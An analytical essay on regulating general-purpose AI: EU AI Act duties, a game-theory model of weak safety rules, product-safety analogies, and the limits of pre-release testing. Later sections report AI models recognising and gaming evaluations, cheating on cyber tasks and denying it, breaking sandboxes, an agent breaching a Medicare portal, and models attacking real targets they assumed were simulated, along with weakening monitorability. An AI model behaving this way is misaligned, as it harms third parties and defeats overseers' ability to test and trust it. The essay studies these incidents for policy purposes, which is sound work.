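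The duties cover models that show "significant generality". As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines ask whether the developer used more than 10^23 operations for training and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess or transcribes speech doesn't count, however much computing went into it. The provider of a general-purpose model must:

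- keep technical documentation on its design, training, data and energy use, for the authorities to inspect on request
- give companies that build on the model information about its acceptable uses, its technical design and the data behind it
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model is classed as having "systemic risk", which brings stricter rules. This class covers models whose capabilities could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. The Commission can add models trained with less computation, and a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong.

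Providers in the stricter class must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The American developer's model is in this class, so the developer has to investigate what information it can give about nerve agents, even though the Lyon company's assistant isn't high-risk. The Ghent company doesn't take over these duties by fine-tuning the model a little. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would have to use more than a third of the original computing, which here is 10^25 operations.

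A code of practice fills in the details until there is a harmonised standard. Independent experts led the drafting, in four working groups with about 1,000 participants, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it is meeting its duties. The three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the stricter class and names four dangers that developers must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The developer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, evaluates the model, adds safeguards and keeps monitoring after release.

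Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce all this. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal or recall. The maximum fine is the same as for a large provider of high-risk systems. Toy inspectors have much the same powers, but recalling a model is different from recalling a toy. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off for every customer in minutes, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

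### Do the model rules fit the rest of the Act?

Boine and Rolnick compared the added rules to "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole" in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023), a draft they wrote during the negotiations. The final version of their argument is *Why The AI Act Fails to Understand Generative AI* (2025), which Boine has since updated in the thesis.

One objection to the EU AI Act is that it relies on three assumptions about harm that don't always hold for general-purpose AI. The first is that most harm comes from faulty data, and the second is that most harm comes from important decisions about people's lives. The third, which underlies the Act's training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, is that more capable models are more dangerous. The first two don't fit the case of a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after a Replika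 chatbot had encouraged his plan. Replika sells companionship, which isn't a high-risk use under the Act.

Their most persuasive point is that the high-risk duties come too early for a general-purpose developer. The duties start at the design stage and require training data that suits the people on whom the system will be used, but the developer has usually finished training before anyone thinks of using the model to rank nurses in Ghent. It can't meet the requirements for every possible use in advance, and trying to would defeat the purpose of building one model for everything.

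The Act handles systems with no single purpose by making anyone who gives one a high-risk purpose its provider. Boine's example is a teacher who starts using a chatbot to evaluate pupils and so becomes responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a provider's other duties. In practice the duties would probably fall on the school, but few schools could meet them either. Boine expects such users to ignore the law, avoid the technology or try to comply without the information they need.

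This objection is strong in the teacher's case but weaker in the Ghent company's. The company makes hiring tools for a living and has the right to documentation from the model's developer. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But a company of 20 people may struggle to get a good agreement from one of the world's largest AI companies.

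Boine also points to a gap between the two sets of rules, since a companion app isn't high-risk and its model may be too small for any of the model duties. This may overstate how many apps fall outside both sets, because GPT-3, which Replika used until 2021, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train and would have been above the lower threshold. But only documentation and copyright duties would have applied, and these would have done little for a user in distress.

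Boine and Rolnick would close the gap by regulating whole systems. Every general-purpose system would need a risk assessment and adversarial testing. Providers would also disclose incidents and "hand-patches", the manual fixes made after a model gives a bad answer. Disclosure of hand-patches would be useful to the Ghent company, since a fault patched for one question may remain for a slightly different one.

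In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by the technology industry group CCIA Europe, Ebers (2024) favours regulating AI by risk but doesn't think the rules for AI models do so. He argues that nobody can estimate how likely or severe a harm is without knowing the model's uses. "Systemic risk" refers instead to effects on the EU market or society as a whole, which Ebers considers too vague for a developer to know what to look for.

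Ebers objects to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for three reasons. How dangerous a model is also depends on its design, training and context. Smaller models can be as risky as larger ones, and sometimes perform better. The choice of number was also partly political, because France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

Ebers wrote before the code of practice existed. The code names four dangers, which addresses much of the complaint about vagueness, though each developer still sets its own limit. The lobbying is a reason to review the threshold but doesn't show that it is wrong. The complaint about smaller models is stronger, as the American experience with a 10^26 threshold suggests, but the EU's threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can add models that fall below it.

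Wang and colleagues offer a sensible test for when a technical line like this is justified. They would generally regulate uses and consequences, partly because companies can design around a technical rule. When the EU regulated crops made with recombinant DNA, some seed producers switched to mutating crops randomly with chemicals or radiation, which may be no safer. Wang and colleagues would therefore accept a technical line only if rules on uses were impractical, the danger was severe and came from the technology itself, and the benefits outweighed the costs. Knowledge of nerve agents probably meets those conditions, but a tutor's algebra mistakes don't, because a rule for tutoring apps could deal with them directly.

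### What happens when only the app makers face a safety rule

Most governments have focused their requirements on applications. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that don't host a frontier developer, including the EU. Apart from the EU, none legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The binding duties that exist fall mostly on companies that use, buy or supply applications.

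Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this could make products less safe. Their model has a regulator and two companies. The generalist builds a general-purpose system, and the specialist adapts it for a particular market. They act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
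2. The companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how much safety to build in, and pays for it.
4. The specialist decides how much to add, and pays for that.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies share. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes. With an even split:

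generalist's profit = ½ × final safety − (generalist's contribution)²

specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (specialist's contribution)²

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 and the final safety level is 0.50. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, which is slightly below the level the product already reaches. Because the specialist must now reach 0.49 whatever the generalist does, the generalist contributes nothing and leaves the specialist to meet the requirement alone.

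| | No regulation | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist's contribution | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Specialist's contribution | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

The loss of safety here is tiny, but with these formulas any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 would also reduce safety, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak rule for the specialist backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. If the companies bargain over the split after hearing the rule, the generalist can end up with about 88% of the revenue, and the final safety level is still 0.49.

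Rules that cover both companies work much better. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't have achieved this with a promise alone, because without a law to make it credible, the specialist would have saved money by doing less once the generalist had finished.

A strict rule for the specialist alone would also raise safety. If the specialist had to reach 1.00 and the split stayed even, the product would reach that level, but the generalist would contribute only about 0.29 and the specialist would make no profit. The example is therefore a strong argument against weak rules for specialists, but its case for regulating both companies depends more on how the cost of safety is divided between them.

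All this depends on the large assumptions that safety is a single number the regulator can measure perfectly, that safer products earn more, and that each company can work out what the other will do. It also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out, which is plausible for a filter on a tutoring app but not for the chemistry assistant, whose provider can't remove the model's knowledge of nerve agents. If safety work were much more expensive for the specialist, it would withdraw unless the generalist did more, which would limit how far the generalist could cut back.

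The model also leaves out lawsuits and competition between developers, either of which could give the generalist another reason to be careful. Laufer and colleagues ran nearly 50,000 simulated games of a version where the companies also invest in performance and found the same backfiring, but they didn't study real companies.

The EU regulates both the Ghent company and its supplier when the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Below that threshold, the company must still meet the high-risk duties, while the supplier mainly has to provide documents and respect copyright. This is closer to the arrangement that can backfire, especially if the standards for hiring tools turn out to be weak.

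### Chemicals and engines also have many uses

Defenders of the product analogy can reply that the law has long dealt with goods that have many purposes. The same solvent may go into paint, glue and a degreaser. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes of a substance a year must assess hazards such as toxicity and flammability. If the substance is hazardous, the company must also work out how people can handle it safely in each use the company knows about, and give customers this information with a safety data sheet. A customer with a different use can ask the supplier to include it in the assessment. If the supplier does not, the customer normally has to assess that use itself or stop.

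Engines follow a similar pattern. A diesel engine may end up in a digger or a generator. An authority must approve the engine type's exhaust emissions before the engine goes on sale. The engine's maker must also supply installation instructions, which the digger's builder has to follow, but the maker isn't expected to prove that the digger won't tip over.

Wang and colleagues explain that American liability law also divides responsibility. The supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product that turned out to be defective. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a template bill for US states that would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, so that responsibility matches the ability to test and safeguard the model.

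The comparison with chemicals works well for dangers that stay with a model wherever it is used. A developer can test a model for knowledge of nerve agents without knowing about the company in Lyon, much as a chemical company can test a solvent for toxicity without knowing who will buy it. The information that the AI Act requires developers to give their customers roughly corresponds to a safety data sheet. The Act has no close equivalent of the process through which a chemical company's customer can get a new use assessed, and adding one for high-risk uses would be worthwhile.

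The comparison with chemicals is weaker when a model's behaviour depends on the customer. Relabelling a solvent does not change its toxicity, but a customer can change how a model treats job applicants with a few lines of instructions, or remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. Chemical suppliers also have agreed tests for toxicity and a manageable list of uses, whereas users can put a chatbot to a new use simply by typing a different request.

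Wang and colleagues argue that the component rule would also be hard to apply in court, because it depends on telling the component from the rest of the product. Nobody can cleanly divide a fine-tuned model into the part the developer made and the part the customer changed, the way an investigator can take a cracked engine out of a digger. Judges would have to examine each modification, which would make lawsuits longer and more expensive. Because a few large companies control the models everyone else depends on, Wang and colleagues don't conclude that developers should escape responsibility.

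Often, though, the parts are easier to separate than this suggests. Many companies use a model unmodified and add only instructions. A tester could then run the same 1,000 CVs through the finished tool, through the model with neutral instructions, and through the finished tool with a different model. The developer would have to explain the bias if it disappeared only when the model changed, and the Ghent company would have to explain it if it disappeared when the instructions changed.

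Comparing models' test results with the behavior of many products built on them would do much to settle whether regulators should assess models or finished products. If a model's results reliably predicted how the products built on it behaved, regulators could approve models much as they approve engines. If the results changed unpredictably from product to product, regulators would have to test each finished product, and checks on the model would be useful mainly for dangers like weapons knowledge.

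It would also help if an authority recorded, for each serious incident, who noticed the fault, which company could fix it and whether that company had the information it needed. Testing the backfiring theory would be harder, since developers sell much the same models everywhere and rarely publish what they spend on safety for particular customers. The Commission could start by asking developers whether they have left safeguards out of models sold to companies that have high-risk duties of their own.

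## Whether tests before release can show that a model is safe

Dividing duties between a model's developer and its customers only helps if their tests can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that tests can't do this for advanced AI. It describes the product safety model as a loop in which a company builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. The loop works only if a test before sale predicts what happens afterwards and harm begins with the sale, both of which are true of toy trains.

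### Korzekwa's two claims

His first claim is that nobody can yet evaluate a finished AI system reliably. One reason is that a system may learn something that only looks like success. Researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp an object, and it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people scoring it. Another reason is that people can't always check a system's solution. An evolutionary program designed a circuit that worked, but the researchers never found out how it worked.

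A system whose goals conflict with people's also has a reason to behave well during a test. Korzekwa gives an example from simulated evolution, in which the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then rose, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs in the test environment and stop copying there. These tiny programs had no plans, but they evolved this behaviour because Ofria's test favoured any mutant that could pass it.

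The second claim is that a capable AI system could do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, whereas a faulty brake line endangers the public only when the car is on the road. The system might escape the test environment by exploiting a hardware flaw or manipulating someone involved in its development. Product rules prevent harm by limiting influence to systems that have passed a check, but Korzekwa worries about systems that seek influence nobody has given them.

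He thinks a good overall system might well include product rules, especially early on, while regulators are still learning, and he declines to propose an alternative. He also says he is no expert on product safety law, and the loop he criticises leaves out much of it, including recalls and the duty to investigate complaints. His evidence in 2023 came mostly from small experiments, but by the end of 2026 there was much better evidence on both claims.

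### Models that suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November 2026. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that AISI published on 2 December. The figure doesn't measure how often the model decided that it was in a test, or behaved differently as a result.

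Even so, it could greatly reduce what a clean result is worth. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent runs, there is a rule of thumb that the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Suppose a model gets through 1,000 runs without a serious failure, and considers that it might be in a test in 960 of them:

counting all the runs: 3/1,000 = 0.3%

counting only the runs without suspicion: 3/40 = 7.5%

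The first figure is right if suspicion makes no difference to the model's behaviour, and the second is right if suspicion always makes the model behave well. A regulator therefore needs to know how common suspicion is and how much it changes behaviour.

In November, Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). But compared with other recent Claude models, its output more often included suspicions that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

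Anthropic also looked for a model's unstated suspicion that it was being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The table combines the sandbox results with these scores, which come from cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

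| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

A sceptic could say that the newer models only look safer because they are better at spotting tests. Suppose awareness affected 32% of Mythos 5's sandbox runs and 43% of Mythos 5.2's, and that it prevents all misbehaviour. The misbehaviour would then come entirely from the other runs, whose share fell from 68% to 57%. That would reduce the total only slightly:

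39% × 57/68 ≈ 33%

On these assumptions, most of the fall to 3.1% must have another cause, such as better training. The calculation is rough because it applies scores from one kind of test to another. Awareness in the sandbox may have been much higher.

cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction. The company acknowledges part of the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. Researchers do have a way to study the effect. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

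Tests of ability have a related weakness, since a model that cheats may score highly without having the ability the test was meant to measure. AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most didn't admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its detection program may have missed some cases.

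These results support Korzekwa's first claim, with the qualification that tests can reveal problems. Testers found the cheating and found that Mythos 5 often went outside its sandbox. A bad result is good evidence of a problem, but a clean result is weaker evidence that there isn't one. The same is true of toys, but a model may also respond to being tested, which a toy can't do.

Car regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently during tests. In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and turn on their full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU later added road tests with portable equipment. AI testers could also make their tests more realistic, but an agent tested on real systems can damage them.

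### Harm before release

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of public models and had been assigned to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access.

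OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's staff didn't notice the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach about a week later. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been affected.

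AISI also had an accident in July, while testing the cybersecurity skills of Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had given the model internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. The safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

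AISI's researchers then recreated the test in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent. A model may therefore behave better in a test because it suspects one, or do real damage because it wrongly believes that nothing around it is real.

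For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. That seems right, since a model that so readily concludes it is in a simulation could do the same after release.

Anthropic found four more incidents, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four. The company then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

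Korzekwa was therefore right that harm can come before release. The evidence is much weaker for his further fear that an AI system could escape and cause a catastrophe. In the Medicare case, the agent went too far while researching its assigned subject, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had ongoing access.

Other products can also cause harm during testing. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was a test vehicle, and clinical trials sometimes injure volunteers. Lawmakers have responded by regulating the tests. California requires a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads, and an American drug company must normally apply to the FDA and wait 30 days before it gives an experimental drug to people. Korzekwa's second claim is a strong objection to treating AI like toys, but a weaker one to treating it like cars or medicines.

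### The dispute over the AI Act's research exemption

The FDA controls drug trials, but Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. The exemption was meant to protect innovation, and it lets a university or start-up experiment without first preparing a product file.

In October 2026 the European Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

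The companies' best argument is the plain wording. If a developer was testing an unreleased model, the exemption seems to cover the test, however badly it went. The Commission could answer in three ways:

- The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents reached real computers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A simulated test with an accidental internet connection doesn't fit that definition well.
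- Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. This duty would mean little if nothing before release counted. The companies could reply that it starts only when a model is on the market.
- The exemption applies only before release. A company that tests a model it already sells, or uses one in its own business, has a much weaker claim to it.

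The second argument looks the most promising, because it relies on a duty that lawmakers wrote for these developers. It still wouldn't cover every incident, because the duty concerns systemic risks in the EU. An intrusion into an Australian portal is at most a sign that a company's controls might fail in Europe too. Lawmakers could settle the matter by keeping the exemption for ordinary research but requiring containment and incident reports for tests of the most capable models. The new product liability directive has a similar gap for products that are still in testing.

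### Why the analogy works better for Waymo

Waymo's driverless taxis show what good evidence of safety looks like. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses measures that outsiders understand, so they can debate whether the comparison is fair.

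The amount of driving matters as much as the result. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, how far driverless cars would have to travel without a single death to show that they were no deadlier than American drivers. The answer comes from the same rule of thumb as before:

3 / 275 million miles ≈ 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles

This was about the human rate at the time. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 270 million miles gives good evidence about injury crashes but much less about fatal ones.

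Waymo is the most favourable case, yet almost none of this evidence could have come from a test before release. Earlier tests only had to show that the cars were safe enough to begin carrying passengers, and Waymo collected the evidence by using them carefully on real trips.

Waymo's record depends on four things that are harder to get for a general-purpose agent.

A Waymo car has a bounded task. It drives people between two points in places the company has chosen, though those limits can be in the wrong place. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept driving on city streets. An agent that handles email, writes software and researches medical spending has no dividing line as obvious as the one between freeways and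 city streets. A company could cut off its internet access, but that would make it much less useful.

A human baseline is also hard to establish. Police and insurers have counted crashes for decades, so researchers know roughly how many crashes people have per mile. Nobody knows how often office workers exceed their authority per thousand tasks, and a task can be anything from fixing a typo to rebuilding a payroll system. Researchers could measure a baseline for a narrower job, such as processing refunds, by giving the same cases to staff and to the agent.

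A crash rate is accurate only if people notice the crashes. Dented cars and injured passengers are hard to miss, but OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the Medicare breach. The count also has to restart, at least partly, when the product changes. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about ten weeks later. Ordinary use over that period would reveal a fault that appears in one task in 10,000, but might not reveal one that appears in one in a billion.

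Finally, Waymo can recall its cars. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that it had issued two safety recalls by 30 November, though one had no fix yet. Waymo operates the fleet, so it can take cars off the road or change their software. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers just as quickly, but can't undo what an agent has already done to somebody else's files. The developer may also not know what to fix, because the cause of a model's belief that real people are simulated is harder to find than a bad rule about construction closures.

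### Checks during development and staged release

Some of the proposed repairs would move the checks earlier. Anthropic already reviews new models before using them internally, and monitors models during training and evaluation. After its accident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of test runs, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also reassessed the tests' design.

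These checks address Korzekwa's second claim better than his first. Ordinary security work can prevent an accidental internet connection without anyone having to understand the model's goals. A regulator could require such precautions now, as biosafety rules do for laboratories. But testing earlier does not make a test harder for a model to recognise. Tighter controls may also make tests less realistic, so developers have to weigh the risk of an accident against the risk of learning less.

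Staged release lets a small group use a model before everyone else can, or gives different groups different versions. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

This works well against criminals, because it keeps the riskiest abilities away from most of them. It does less about a model that misbehaves by itself, since a respectable hospital could deploy the same agent as anyone else. The safeguards are also hard to judge from outside. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust. The drop could mean that fewer harmless requests were blocked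 by mistake or that a greater number of dangerous ones got through, and the total doesn't show which.

Waymo's expansion suggests a stricter version. A developer could begin with tasks whose results people can reverse, such as drafting documents, and give the agent access to payments or other organisations' systems only after it had completed a set number of tasks with few serious errors. The developer would gain evidence from real use while mistakes still did little harm. But it would also lose sales, so few companies are likely to wait long unless their competitors have to as well.

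### Monitoring after release

Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions or written reasoning. If the monitor detects something dangerous, it can block the action before any harm occurs. This is better than a toy recall, which usually comes after the first injuries.

But monitoring is becoming less reliable. AISI has tracked the properties that make models easy to monitor, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This evidence comes from tests before release, so it has the limits of such tests. Still, it would be unwise to excuse weak testing by assuming that monitors will catch what the tests miss.

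Developers can correct an earlier judgement after incidents. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Drug regulators similarly learn from side effects, but waiting for harm to occur is a poor way to learn about catastrophic risks.

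### Government approval and the role of the United States

Congress hasn't given any agency the power to approve AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but not to wait for permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Federal testing has depended on agreements with the companies, under which government scientists can warn a company about a model but can't forbid its release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. That November the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after the model came out. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed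 the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Britain's experience shows how much such arrangements depend on the company. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. AISI had paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests at the time, though it is unclear whether that was the reason. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 two months later. The evaluators who now work inside some companies also need those companies' consent.

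Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law that would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training and the waiting period address Korzekwa's point about timing, because they would apply before a model goes on sale. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

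The strongest argument for requiring government approval is that it reverses the burden of proof. Under a voluntary system, officials who suspect a problem have to persuade the company to wait. If release required approval, the company would have to persuade officials to allow the release, which would give it a commercial reason to produce better evidence. Competitors would face the same delay, so a cautious company would lose less by waiting.

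Requiring approval before release wouldn't make the tests more reliable. The FDA can rely on clinical trials because a pill works the same way inside and outside a trial, but a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. An AI agency that relied on good test results could therefore officially endorse a dangerous model, and customers might then take fewer precautions. The agency could do better by requiring developers to measure that difference in behaviour, and by first approving a model for a limited set of tasks. It could then approve it for more tasks as evidence from real use came in, and withdraw approval after a serious incident.
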